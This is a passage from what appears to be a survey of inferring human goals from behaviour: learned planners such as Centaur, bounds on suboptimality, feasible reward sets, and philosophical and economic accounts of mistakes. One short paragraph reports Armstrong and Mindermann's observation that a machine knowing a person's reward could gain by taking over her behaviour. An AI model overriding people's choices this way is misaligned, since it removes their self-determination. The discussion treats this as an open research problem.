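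If people behave this way, a person's policy in one environment is a single random draw, so watching her there for longer reveals her policy but leaves her goals uncertain. Watching her on other journeys would help if she chose those routes separately.

### General models of human choice

Researchers could also learn a planner from the many psychology experiments in which they know what participants could earn. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected 160 such experiments, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and wrote each one out as text. They trained a large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict the participants' choices, and called the result Centaur.

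Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments used to compare them. On average, it gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It also did better than the original Llama on experiments that weren't in its training data, including a task with a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships, a task with three options instead of two, and a logical reasoning task.

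These results concern choices, and Centaur doesn't produce a reward function. But an observer could in principle use it to infer rewards, in the same way that Shah and colleagues' known-reward algorithm uses its planner. He would describe a person's situation to Centaur with many different payoffs and find the payoffs that make her choices most probable.

This would work only if Centaur's predictions depend on the payoffs in the right way. A person choosing between two slot machines usually sticks with the same one, so a model that always predicts her last choice will do well. Such a model is useless for inferring goals, because it makes the same predictions whatever she wants.

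Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found signs of this problem by letting Centaur make a series of choices by itself. In one task, the better of two slot machines became the worse one halfway through. People switch machines after a few trials, but some runs of Centaur never did. The original Llama predicted individual choices less accurately than Centaur but switched more like a person. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur did worse than a specialised model at both predicting and imitating people.

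Other evidence suggests that such models do use what participants see. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments. Replacing the details of the options and outcomes with vague phrases such as "some points" accounted for about 76% of the total loss in what the models had learned, and made their predictions worse than chance. Removing the instructions accounted for only about 12%.

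The result for outcomes is encouraging, but the result for instructions is less so, because participants often learn their aim from the instructions. If everyone in an experiment has the same aim, a model can predict their choices without the instructions. To infer goals, it would also have to predict how the same people would behave with a different aim, and testing it under one aim doesn't show whether it can.

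### Do learned biases carry over?

To infer unknown goals, a learned planner has to work on tasks it wasn't trained on. For Centaur, the evidence on new tasks is positive but modest. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a larger collection covering 208,000 people. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted better than the model it was built from by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

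The smaller models generalized less well. All fourteen of Oh and Gobet's models beat the best untrained model on familiar experiments, but only three beat it on 18 new ones. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models' predictions have not been validated for kinds of experiment outside the training data.

Even a change of participants can make a network's predictions less accurate. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) studied networks that predict what share of people will choose one gamble over another. A network trained on the choices of students and others in a laboratory had a typical error of about 7 percentage points on new gambles from the same study, but about 17 points on similar gambles in an online study.

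Thomas and colleagues attributed much of the difference to noise because the online participants' choices were closer to fifty-fifty even when one gamble was clearly better. They adjusted the laboratory network by assuming that some online participants guessed and the rest chose more erratically, which reduced the error to about 12 points. An observer using the laboratory planner without this adjustment would mistake the online participants' extra noise for a weaker interest in money.

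Simple theories may transfer to new groups of people more reliably than flexible models. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compares two economic theories of risk with two machine-learning methods. The machine-learning methods predicted slightly better within most groups of participants, but the economic theories were more reliable when fitted to one group and used to predict another. This fits Shah and colleagues' recommendation of a middle ground between learning flexibly and relying on what researchers already know about human biases.

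These tests are about groups, but an observer usually wants to know about one person. Shah and colleagues' method assumes that the same person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The data behind Centaur can't be used to test this assumption because they don't track individuals across experiments. Personal details don't make up for the missing data, since Binz and colleagues found that telling language models a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results barely changed how well the models predicted that person's choices.

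All of these tests also involved known payoffs. A more direct test would be to infer hidden payoffs from people's choices, using a planner learned on other experiments, and compare the estimates with the true payoffs. Shah and colleagues ran this kind of test with simulated demonstrators instead of people.

Such a test would still treat the payoffs as the participants' goals. An online worker who clicks at random in a gambling study may be confused about the odds, or she may want to finish quickly. Researchers can't tell from the payoffs whether she is making a mistake.

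## Limiting how suboptimal people can be without modelling how they plan

An observer can leave the planner unspecified and assume only that it works fairly well. He chooses a number $\epsilon$, assumes that the person loses at most $\epsilon$ compared with the best policy available to her, and keeps every reward function consistent with that assumption. Shah and colleagues relied on a vaguer version of this assumption when they started training from an optimal planner. When the limit is explicit, the observer can work out exactly what it excludes.

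### Which reward functions remain

The calculation uses a person's *occupancy measure*, the share of her discounted time that she spends taking each action in each state:

$$d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\, a_t = a\}\Big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose the student with a discount factor of 0.5 starts at the beach and always takes the red bus. She spends half her discounted time taking it from the beach on the first day, and the other half taking it from the library on all later days.

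Multiplying each share by its reward and adding up gives her average reward, $r \cdot d$. Her loss is the difference between the highest average any policy could earn and her own:

$$\mathrm{Loss}(r, d) = \max_{d'} \, r \cdot d' - r \cdot d.$$

The *feasible reward set* contains every $r$ for which this loss is at most $\epsilon$. The observer has to fix the scale of the rewards first, because dividing them all by a thousand would bring any loss below $\epsilon$. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all states and actions. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, a reward function is feasible exactly when there are numbers $v(s)$ such that

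$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu(s)\, v(s) - r \cdot d \le \epsilon.$$

The first condition forces $v(s)$ to be at least the best total reward achievable from $s$, so the second can hold only if her loss is at most $\epsilon$. If her loss is at most $\epsilon$, setting $v$ to the optimal values satisfies both conditions. Both are linear in $r$ and $v$, so standard software can search the set quickly. Neither condition describes how she plans.

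A person chooses between options A and B, whose rewards satisfy $R_A + R_B = 1$. If she always picks A, she loses nothing when A is better and $R_B - R_A = 1 - 2R_A$ when B is better. If we assume she loses at most $\epsilon = 0.2$, then $R_A$ must be at least 0.4. If she instead picks each option half the time, she earns 0.5 on average, so her loss is the better option's reward minus 0.5. Assuming $\epsilon = 0.1$ then means that $R_A$ must be between 0.4 and 0.6.

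| Declared $\epsilon$ | $R_A$ if she always picks A | $R_A$ if she picks each half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 1 | exactly 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Unlike most of the restrictions so far, this one deals with reversed goals directly. Suppose the person who always picks A cares only about A, so $R_A = 1$. The fully negated reward function, on the same scale, is $R_A = 0$ and $R_B = 1$. Under it she would lose 1, far more than the allowed 0.2, so the observer can rule it out. If her preference is mild, the observer may not be able to rule out its reverse. For example, if $R_A$ is really 0.55, the reversed value of 0.45 is still in the set. As in Everitt and colleagues' regret bound, the losses under $r$ and $-r$ add up to the difference between the best and worst policies, so both can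 be feasible only if that difference is at most $2\epsilon$.

Bounding the loss doesn't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's other two degenerate explanations. If the person cares about nothing, $R_A$ is 0.5, and she loses nothing whatever she does. If she wants to do exactly what she does, $R_A$ is 1, and she also loses nothing. To rule out the second explanation, the observer can watch someone else who has the same goals but behaves differently. The person who picks each option half the time would lose 0.5 if $R_A$ were 1, which a bound of 0.1 doesn't allow.

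### Learning from people who do slightly worse

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who watches one optimal expert and several weaker ones. Their example is a racing team with professional drivers, test drivers and young trainees. The observer knows an upper limit $\xi_i$ on how much less total reward the $i$-th weaker expert earns than the optimal one, from any starting state.

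In the simplest case, the expert takes action 1, a weaker expert takes action 2, and both then reach the same state and act alike. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The expert's choice shows that action 1 is at least as good as action 2. If the weaker expert does at most 0.5 worse than the expert, action 1 is at most 0.5 better than action 2. On a square with one action's reward on each axis, this limit removes a quarter of the area that remained after accounting for the expert's choice.

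Poiani and colleagues prove a general version. Let $\zeta(s,a)$ be how much worse an action is than the expert's action in the same state. Let $\pi_i$ be the weaker expert's policy and $N_i(s)$ the discounted number of times she visits state $s$. Her loss is the sum of all her mistakes, so the observer knows that

$$\sum_s N_i(s) \sum_a \pi_i(a \mid s)\, \zeta(s,a) \le \xi_i,$$

where the inner sum covers only actions the expert never takes. If she takes such an action often, it can't be very bad. The observer learns nothing from someone who copies the expert, and nothing about actions that neither of them takes. The most informative person is one who acts very differently from the expert and does nearly as well.

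This information requires extra data. In the hardest problems, the number of samples the observer needs grows at least in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest action a weaker expert takes.

### When nobody is an expert

Most people who want help with a task aren't watching an optimal expert do it. Kim and colleagues drop the expert and keep only the reward functions that satisfy every demonstrator's bound. More people can only shrink this set. A new demonstrator with occupancy measure $d'$ and bound $\epsilon'$ removes something exactly when

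$$\epsilon' < \max_{r} \, \mathrm{Loss}(r, d'),$$

where $r$ ranges over the reward functions that are still feasible. In other words, at least one of them must imply that she loses more than her bound allows.

They also give a condition that is easier to check but much stricter. Suppose earlier demonstrators used $|Z|$ different state-action pairs, and the newcomer spends a share $\alpha$ of her time on pairs that none of them used. The set shrinks if her bound $\epsilon'$ is below $\alpha/|Z|$. The proof uses a reward function that assigns the same positive reward to every pair already used and zero to the rest. The earlier demonstrators lose nothing under it, while the newcomer loses $\alpha/|Z|$. With 400 pairs and $\alpha = 0.5$, her bound would have to be below 0.00125.

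#### Two guarantees

Kim and colleagues measure how close the set comes to the truth by its gap, which is the most that the truly optimal policy $d^*$ would lose under any remaining reward function. This measure is one-sided because a small gap means that $d^*$ does well under every remaining reward function, but bad policies may do just as well under some of them. The constant reward function, for example, has a gap of 0.

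Their first guarantee depends on closeness to optimal behaviour:

$$\text{gap} \le \min \big\{ \lVert d - d^* \rVert_1 + \epsilon \big\},$$

where $d$ and $\epsilon$ can be any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures and bounds. Under any remaining reward function, the averaged behaviour loses at most the averaged bound. Switching from it to the optimal policy changes the average reward by at most $\lVert d - d^* \rVert_1$, because no reward exceeds 1. If A is better and one person always picks it, the distance is 0 and the gap is at most her bound of 0.2. At $R_A = 0.4$ it is exactly 0.2.

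The second guarantee is for demonstrators who are all far from optimal but have different strengths. Let $\tilde r$ be a wrong reward function, under which the optimal policy loses more than $\delta$. The observer can exclude it if there is a demonstrator $k$, and some reward function $r'$ under which $d^*$ is optimal, that meet two requirements:

- Under $r'$, her loss is between $\epsilon_k - \delta$ and $\epsilon_k$, so her bound is nearly exact.
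- The optimal policy beats her by more under $\tilde r$ than it does under $r'$.

Her loss under $\tilde r$ is the optimal policy's loss plus the amount by which that policy outperforms her. The first term is more than $\delta$ and the second is more than $\epsilon_k - \delta$, so her loss exceeds her bound of $\epsilon_k$. If some demonstrator excludes every wrong $\tilde r$ in this way, the gap is at most $\delta$.

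The second requirement is very hard to meet, although Kim and colleagues describe the guarantee as requiring only sufficient coverage. The optimal policy's lead under $r'$ can't be negative, so under $\tilde r$ it has to do strictly better than at least one demonstrator. Suppose A is the right choice and $\tilde r$ puts all the reward on B. Always picking A is then the worst possible policy under $\tilde r$ and can't do better than any demonstrator, so the theorem can't guarantee a gap below 1, the largest possible. The same difficulty arises in larger problems with any reward function that rewards only an action the optimal policy never takes. The demonstrators' bounds may well exclude such reward functions, but this theorem doesn't show that they do.

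#### Why a crowd can mislead other methods

Kim and colleagues also prove that two standard alternatives can have a large error however tight the closeness guarantee is. Suppose one person picks A 95% of the time, with a bound of 0.05, and a hundred others always pick B, with a bound of 1. A bound of 1 excludes no reward functions, so the hundred have no effect on the feasible set. Always picking A therefore loses at most about 0.05 under any reward function in that set. Maximum entropy IRL with a fixed noise level for each person pools all the choices and assigns B a much higher reward. Estimating each person's noise, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* does, probably wouldn't help, because the hundred consistent people would look like the experts.

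The other alternative learns from rankings of behaviour. In the proof, A is the best of three options and C the worst. A demonstrator who picks A and two who nearly always pick B are each ranked above one who picks C. All three rankings are correct, but none compares A with B. The method puts the whole reward on B because B appears in more of the higher-ranked behaviour.

In both proofs, the feasible set does better partly because the observer starts with more information, namely a correct limit on how suboptimal each person can be.

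#### Portals and arithmetic

The first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that moved a walker from one square to another. Simulated people knew about some portals and ignored the rest. In one test, the first person knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to the twentieth, who knew them all and acted optimally. In the other test, each person knew a different single portal. The table shows how much the optimal policy lost under the inferred reward function, averaged over 20 random maps.

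| Demonstrators | Method | One person | Twenty people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second test is more impressive because nobody in it was close to optimal. The coverage theorem can't predict this result, though Kim and colleagues say it does. A reward function could reward only standing still on a central square. A walker with that reward function could spend about 60% of her discounted time there, so the theorem can't guarantee a gap below about 0.6 on this grid.

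The score shares the gap's weakness that a constant reward function would get a perfect 0. The researchers chose from the set in a way that avoided constant rewards. The score also doesn't measure how well a machine would do if it pursued the inferred reward.

For the second experiment, they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems that call for tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The model scored a fully correct solution above one with a single wrong tool 64% of the time when trained on one demonstrator and 75% of the time when trained on all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

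However, the feasible-set method's training objective also used a set of bad solutions with "unknown" in every line, and it rewarded whatever the demonstrators did that these solutions didn't. The demonstrators differed from these solutions only in making the correct tool calls. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the bounds.

### Where the bound would come from

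Both experiments used a bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator, from the walker who knew one portal to the one who knew all twenty. Applying the method to real people would require justifying the choice of bound.

Poiani and colleagues show how to derive a bound without knowing the rewards if the observer knows why a person falls short. For example, she may plan perfectly but with a discount factor of $\gamma'$ instead of $\gamma$. With rewards between 0 and 1, she then loses at most

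$$\frac{2\,|\gamma - \gamma'|}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}.$$

For discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is about 1.8, out of a possible total of 10. For 0.9 and 0.8 it is 10, which excludes no reward functions. The paper gives a similar formula for someone with mistaken beliefs about transition probabilities. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and a hiker thinks her chance of falling is 1% when it is 5%, the formula gives 14.4, more than the maximum possible loss of 10. An observer who knows this much about a person already has a model of her planner, and would exclude more reward functions by using it directly.

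Without such knowledge, the bound is a claim about what the person wants. If someone always picks A, "she loses at most 0.2" and "$R_A$ is at least 0.4" are the same statement. Test results don't avoid this, because lap times measure how much a racing driver loses only if her goal is to drive fast laps, and an observer who already knows her goal has little left to infer.

An experiment with people shows how the right bound can depend on the goal. It tested a method that Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, had applied to Microsoft's advertising auctions. Microsoft sees what advertisers bid but not what a click is worth to them. The method assumes that an advertiser earns at most $\epsilon$ less than she would have earned with the best fixed bid. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos kept every combination of click value and $\epsilon$ that fitted the bids,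 rather than choosing $\epsilon$ in advance. A larger $\epsilon$ allows a wider range of click values, so the observer still has to judge which $\epsilon$ is believable.

Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, ran such auctions with 120 people. They assigned each person a value per click of between 21 and 45 coins, conveyed either directly or through the person's payoffs. They then estimated that value as the one that made the person's loss smallest. In the auction format common among search companies, the typical error was 26%, compared with 29% and 31% for two methods that assume bidders are in equilibrium. So assuming only that losses are small worked about as well as the stronger assumption of equilibrium.

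But bidders with low values lost more. Late in the game, bidders with the highest value earned less than 6% below what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value fell more than 50% short. The difference was smaller in coins, but bidders with low values still lost more. They kept bidding too high, perhaps because bidding sensibly meant losing most auctions. The method treated this overbidding as evidence of a higher value, and in the common format its estimates of the lowest value averaged 137% of the true value. To set the right bound for a bidder, the observer would have to know her value, which is what he is trying to infer.

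#### Bounds that are too low or too high

A bound that is too low excludes the true reward function. Suppose a person always picks A out of habit, although $R_A$ is only 0.3 and her real loss is 0.4. An observer who sets the bound at 0.2 concludes that $R_A$ is at least 0.4, and watching her for longer will never correct him. Adding other people won't necessarily expose the error either, because the constant reward function satisfies every bound, so the set of compatible reward functions can never become empty. A bound that is too high is safer but less useful, as the bottom row of the first table shows.

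Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown. They suggest starting with generous bounds and tightening them gradually, while monitoring how well the result performs on held-out data and how badly it violates the constraints. Some reward function always satisfies the constraints, so the observer can't reliably use violations to decide when to stop. The observer can use performance instead, but only with some independent way to tell good results from bad ones.

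The observer might also know that someone loses at least a certain amount. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) allows for a single demonstrator whose loss lies between two known limits. Any lower limit above 0 excludes the constant reward function. It can also reverse the conclusion about which option is better. If the person who always picks A loses between 0.1 and 0.2, then B must be better, and $R_A$ is between 0.4 and 0.45. Her behaviour is the same as before, so the conclusion that B is better comes entirely from the lower limit.

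### Choosing one reward function from the set

A machine that has to act usually needs a single reward function. Kim and colleagues choose the feasible one that gives the demonstrators the largest average advantage over a policy that the observer believes is much worse, such as acting at random. If the only demonstrator always picks A, this rule sets $R_A$ to 1, the largest value allowed. The rule avoids the constant reward function but tends to exaggerate preferences, since she might prefer A only slightly. It can also lead the observer to mistake a habit for a goal if she in fact does no better than the comparison policy.

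Further constraints can narrow the set of possible rewards before one is chosen. One such constraint requires actions that no demonstrator takes to be worse than the best action by some margin. Another uses comparisons between people. Suppose the observer knows that the person who always picks A does at least 0.05 better than the one who picks each option half the time. Then $R_A - 0.5$ is at least 0.05, and the second person's bound of 0.1 limits $R_A$ to values from 0.55 to 0.6. This rules out indifference and a preference for B, but it requires the observer to know who does better.

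Lazzati and colleagues avoid choosing. Their algorithm takes a proposed reward function and estimates how far the demonstrator's behaviour falls short of optimal under it. Suppose an optimal demonstrator eats a muffin instead of cake. A reward of 0.99 for muffins and 1 for cake describes her much better than a reward of 0 for muffins and 1 for cake, but the feasible set excludes both without distinguishing between them.

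Measuring the loss also makes learning practical in large environments. Suppose a person takes the same action in every state the observer has checked, and that action's reward is the same in every state. One unseen exception would change the feasible set completely, because an optimal person who sometimes takes the other action must be indifferent between the two. The observer therefore needs to check every state to find the feasible set. But one exception among a million equally common states barely changes the estimated loss.

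When the machine has to produce a decision rather than a reward function, it can minimise its worst-case loss over the whole set, as Lazzati and Metelli recommend. For the two people above, with no comparison between them, this means tossing a coin, as the second person already did.

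## Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Every restriction on the planner separates the parts of a person's behaviour that reflect what she wants from the parts that are mistakes. The observer can't draw this distinction from her behaviour alone and needs some other basis for it.

More data and faster computers wouldn't remove the need for an assumption about what counts as a mistake. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants, but Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

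Machine learning researchers usually prefer the model that predicts best, but here even a perfect model only lets a machine imitate the person. A perfect model of Alice, the procrastinator who writes her paper on the ninth day, predicts eight days of waiting, so a machine that follows it will also wait eight days. To write the paper on the first day, the machine has to treat the waiting as a mistake, but predicting the waiting accurately doesn't show that it is one. Christiano therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair".

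Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from rationality is any easier than describing everything they do. If researchers did find a principled answer to what the brain optimises, he thinks it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which isn't what people want a machine to optimise. Existing methods work in narrow domains like driving to a destination, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. He expects these methods to fail for designing a city or running a company.

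The line between goals and mistakes also affects when a machine would overrule someone. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that knows a person's reward function and can take over her behaviour. If she doesn't already follow the best policy, the machine gets more of her reward by making her act perfectly than by leaving her alone. They note that their mathematics doesn't yet represent self-determination. A reader of Christiano's essay suggested that a machine should protect people's ability to choose whenever their preferences are unclear. That would be a sensible precaution, but it also rests on an assumption about what matters to people.

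### A few labelled examples

Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions could be quite modest. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which programmers label a few examples. They might tell the machine that people are at least weakly rational, that anchoring is a bias, and that people often fail to think of options they have never seen. Assuming weak rationality excludes the negated planner, and a single labelled mistake excludes the greedy pair, in which a person wants to do exactly what she does.

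The machine would then use these examples to interpret psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias. Without the examples, it would treat such texts only as more behaviour to predict. It could predict that a psychologist will write "people are overconfident" without treating the sentence as evidence about people, much as a voter can predict a dishonest politician's speech without believing it.

In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, the examples aren't enough because goals and biases don't form separate categories. He argues that anchoring is formally very similar to a taste. For example, one shopper pays more for chocolate after seeing a high number, and another pays more after smelling coffee. In both cases, the surroundings change how much the shopper values chocolate, yet most people would call only the first a bias. The brain may also use the same mechanisms for goals and biases, as when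 moral feelings about purity draw on disgust.

A machine in this scenario sorts the labelled cases correctly but makes large errors elsewhere. More intelligence wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't help an image classifier trained on wrongly labelled pictures. Armstrong doesn't establish which scenario is true.

### Would a full model of the brain settle it?

Evidence from the brain can answer some questions that behaviour leaves open. The tourist who chose the café may have overlooked the garden or may not have liked it, and a good enough brain recording could show whether she ever considered it. The smoker who wants to quit is a harder case, because a recording might show both a craving and an intention to stop, and the observer would still have to decide which is her goal.

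Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to illustrate what knowledge of an agent's internal workings can add. Alice holds a full house against a confident Bob, and she might be running either of two programs. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the second estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who reads them can see that Alice wants money if she is running the first and wants to lose to Bob if she is running the second.

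This works only because the programs' variables have names. Suppose an observer finds an unnamed quantity $x$ in Alice's brain that falls as Bob grows more confident, and sees that she calls when $x$ is below one half. If $x$ is her estimated chance of winning, she wants to lose. If it is her estimated chance of losing, she thinks Bob is bluffing and wants to win his money. Checking whether $x$ is usually low when she is about to lose would show what $x$ means to her only if her estimates are roughly accurate, which is an assumption about her planner.

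*Black-box* knowledge of a system covers its outputs for every input, while *white-box* knowledge covers its mechanism. Neither includes labels for which parts of the mechanism are beliefs and which are preferences. An observer could rule out some labellings by adding assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

An efficient description of the brain may separate goals from planning without labelling them correctly. A good description of an ice hockey team separates its aim from its tactics, because only the aim has to change when the teams change ends. If brains are organised in a similar way, any efficient description of them should make the same division. But this doesn't determine the sign of the goal, because a description in which the team hates scoring and always plays against its own wishes also needs only one change. The most efficient division may also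 differ from the one people have in mind when they separate a craving from a goal.

Brains also contain the mechanisms that people use to interpret each other, and a machine could try to copy them. Armstrong worries that there may be no principled way to find those mechanisms without already having them. Christiano can imagine cognitive scientists finding an answer, but he thinks they are more likely to conclude that the question "wasn't well defined".

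### Interpreting Karl

Philosophers have tried to write down the missing rule. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles in his brain, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. Lewis asks how the physical facts determine the rest. He proposes six principles taken from common sense, two of which bear directly on goals:

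- *Rationalization*: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. In the language of decision theory, his action should have the highest expected utility.
- *Charity*: Karl should believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire, in the interpreter's opinion.

Lewis refines Charity to allow for differences in experience. The beliefs of Karl, the person being interpreted, should be roughly those that the interpreter's way of learning would produce from Karl's evidence, and his desires should come from roughly the interpreter's basic values. The match need only be rough because, for example, Karl's upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel.

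Rationalization excludes the negated planner, since a person who always picks the worst action has no good reason for it. But it allows an observer to reverse someone's goals and beliefs together. If a student takes the red bus to the library, the observer could say that she wants to go to the beach and thinks the bus goes there, which would give her a good reason to take it. Charity excludes this explanation if she has ridden the bus a hundred times, because anyone with her evidence would know where it goes. Rationalization also allows the greedy pair, but charity counts against it because hardly anyone has a basic desire to make exactly the movements they make.

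The interpretation therefore depends much on charity, and the interpreter's own standards determine what counts as charitable. Lewis took the idea from Donald Davidson, who wanted a theory that finds a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" by the interpreter's standards. Davidson applied it mainly to language. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argues that an interpreter has to work out what a speaker's words mean and what she believes at the same time. If she says something that sounds false, she may have a false belief, or her words may mean something else. Learning a planner and a reward function together is a very similar problem, and Davidson also solves his with an assumption, which is that speakers are mostly right.

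*Radical interpretation and decision theory* objects that three charitable people with different desires, beliefs and evidence would interpret the same woman in three different ways. It also argues that decision theory can't settle which interpretation is right. Existing versions either leave several interpretations open, don't apply to ordinary people, or need information that the physical facts don't supply. A machine has the further difficulty that it has no human values of its own to base charity on, so its designers would have to supply them.

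Lewis accepts that some cases have no definite answer, such as the confused desires of a compulsive thief, where no interpretation satisfies every principle. But he refuses to believe that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy them all perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that he hadn't found all the principles. This is a credo, as he calls it, rather than an argument. Davidson tolerates more ambiguity and compares it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. The comparison suits two reward functions that differ in scale, but not a reward function and its negative, which would make a machine do opposite things.

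#### The broken calculator

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis changes the method to give brains a larger role. He considers a model of pocket calculator, mass-produced, in which a certain internal state means that a particular number is stored in register 17. One calculator of this model has a defect, so the state no longer has its usual effects. Lewis says that the state still means the same thing, because that is what it means in the model generally. Similarly, if a certain brain state is the desire for fame in people generally, Karl desires fame when he is in that state, even if nothing he does suggests it.

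On this view, one person's goals could be the reverse of what her behaviour suggests. If a student keeps going to the beach while in the brain state that sends most people to the library, she wants to go to the library and is acting against her own wishes. But this can't be true of everyone, because the state counts as wanting to go to the library only if it usually leads people there. Lewis's method therefore rules out the negated pair for humanity as a whole and makes it a testable claim about an individual. The method works only if people's brains are similar enough to compare, and Lewis admits that they may not be.

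### Bets on a coin

Economists have looked for assumptions that ask less of the interpreter. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose three steps:

1. Assume something about preferences that is hard to doubt, so that a person's bets reveal her beliefs.
2. Compare those beliefs with the real probabilities.
3. If they differ, write a theory of the mistake and use it to infer her preferences in other situations.

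Suppose a fair coin has just come up heads six times. A woman can bet on heads, which pays \$1 with probability 0.55 if heads comes up, or on tails, which pays \$1 with probability 0.45 if tails comes up. She bets on tails. If she wants money, and wants it equally whichever way the coin lands, then her probability $p$ for tails must satisfy

$$0.45\,p > 0.55\,(1-p),$$

so $p$ is above 0.55. The real chance is 0.5. The natural explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

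After another six heads, she asks for blueberries if the coin lands tails and huckleberries if it lands heads. The reverse arrangement would also give her each fruit half the time, so an observer who assumed that she knew the odds would learn nothing about which she prefers. An observer who knows that she commits the gambler's fallacy, and so thinks tails is more likely after a run of heads, can conclude that she prefers blueberries because she chose them for tails.

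The assumption about money excludes one version of the negated pair, a woman who hates money and bets against her own interests. It doesn't exclude a woman who pursues money sensibly but always arranges to get the fruit she likes less. To exclude that case, the observer has to assume that she plans the same way for money and for fruit. Shah and colleagues needed the same kind of assumption to apply a planner from tasks with known rewards to other tasks.

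The observer could also deny that she made any mistake. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin concede that a model of a perfectly rational person can reproduce any such behaviour, for example by assuming that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. They prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it predicts what she will do in other situations. That is a good reason for an observer with limited data, but not for Christiano's observer, who already knows everything she would do.

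#### Two theories of one mistake

Sometimes a person has clearly made a mistake, but it is unclear which of her choices was wrong. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who, before labour, predicts that she will give birth without an anaesthetic and would choose to do so. During labour she asks for one. She may have a problem with self-control, in which case her earlier choice was better. Or she may suffer from *projection bias*, the tendency to underestimate how much one's preferences will change with one's condition. In that case she didn't appreciate how bad the pain would be, and her later choice was better.

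Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour that the two theories predict differently. For example, one could ask a woman during labour what she would choose for another birth in two years' time.

| | Self-control problem | Projection bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choice during pregnancy | No anaesthetic | No anaesthetic |
| Choice during labour | Anaesthetic | Anaesthetic |
| Choice during labour for a birth in two years | No anaesthetic | Anaesthetic |
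| Choice that a machine should respect | The one during pregnancy | The one during labour |

If she has a self-control problem, the pain of a distant birth doesn't tempt her, but with projection bias she imagines that birth with her present pain in mind.

Kőszegi and Rabin cite a similar experiment, in which Giordano and colleagues (2002) asked people addicted to heroin how much they would pay for a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those in withdrawal, although the future situation was the same for both. All of them were long-time users, so experience hadn't removed the error. *A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) relies on another rule that economists use, that a person's mistakes disappear once she has experienced the options, so her later choices reveal her preferences. This may be right for unfamiliar products,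 but given the heroin experiment, it seems unsafe to assume for cravings.

Even if a test settled which of the two theories of the birth is right, we would still have to make a judgement. The last row of the table follows only if people in pain know best how bad pain is, or if people at a distance from the pain know best what matters to them.

### Respecting choice without a theory of error

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid that judgement. They note that some people would trust the choice made in advance, because it is free of temptation, while others would trust the choice made in the moment, because a person properly appreciates what is at stake only then. Choices can't settle this disagreement, so Bernheim and Rangel count both choices. In their framework, option $x$ is better for someone than $y$ only if she never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available,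 no matter when she chooses or how the options are presented. By this rule, neither birth is better for the pregnant woman, and an observer has to accept the ambiguity.

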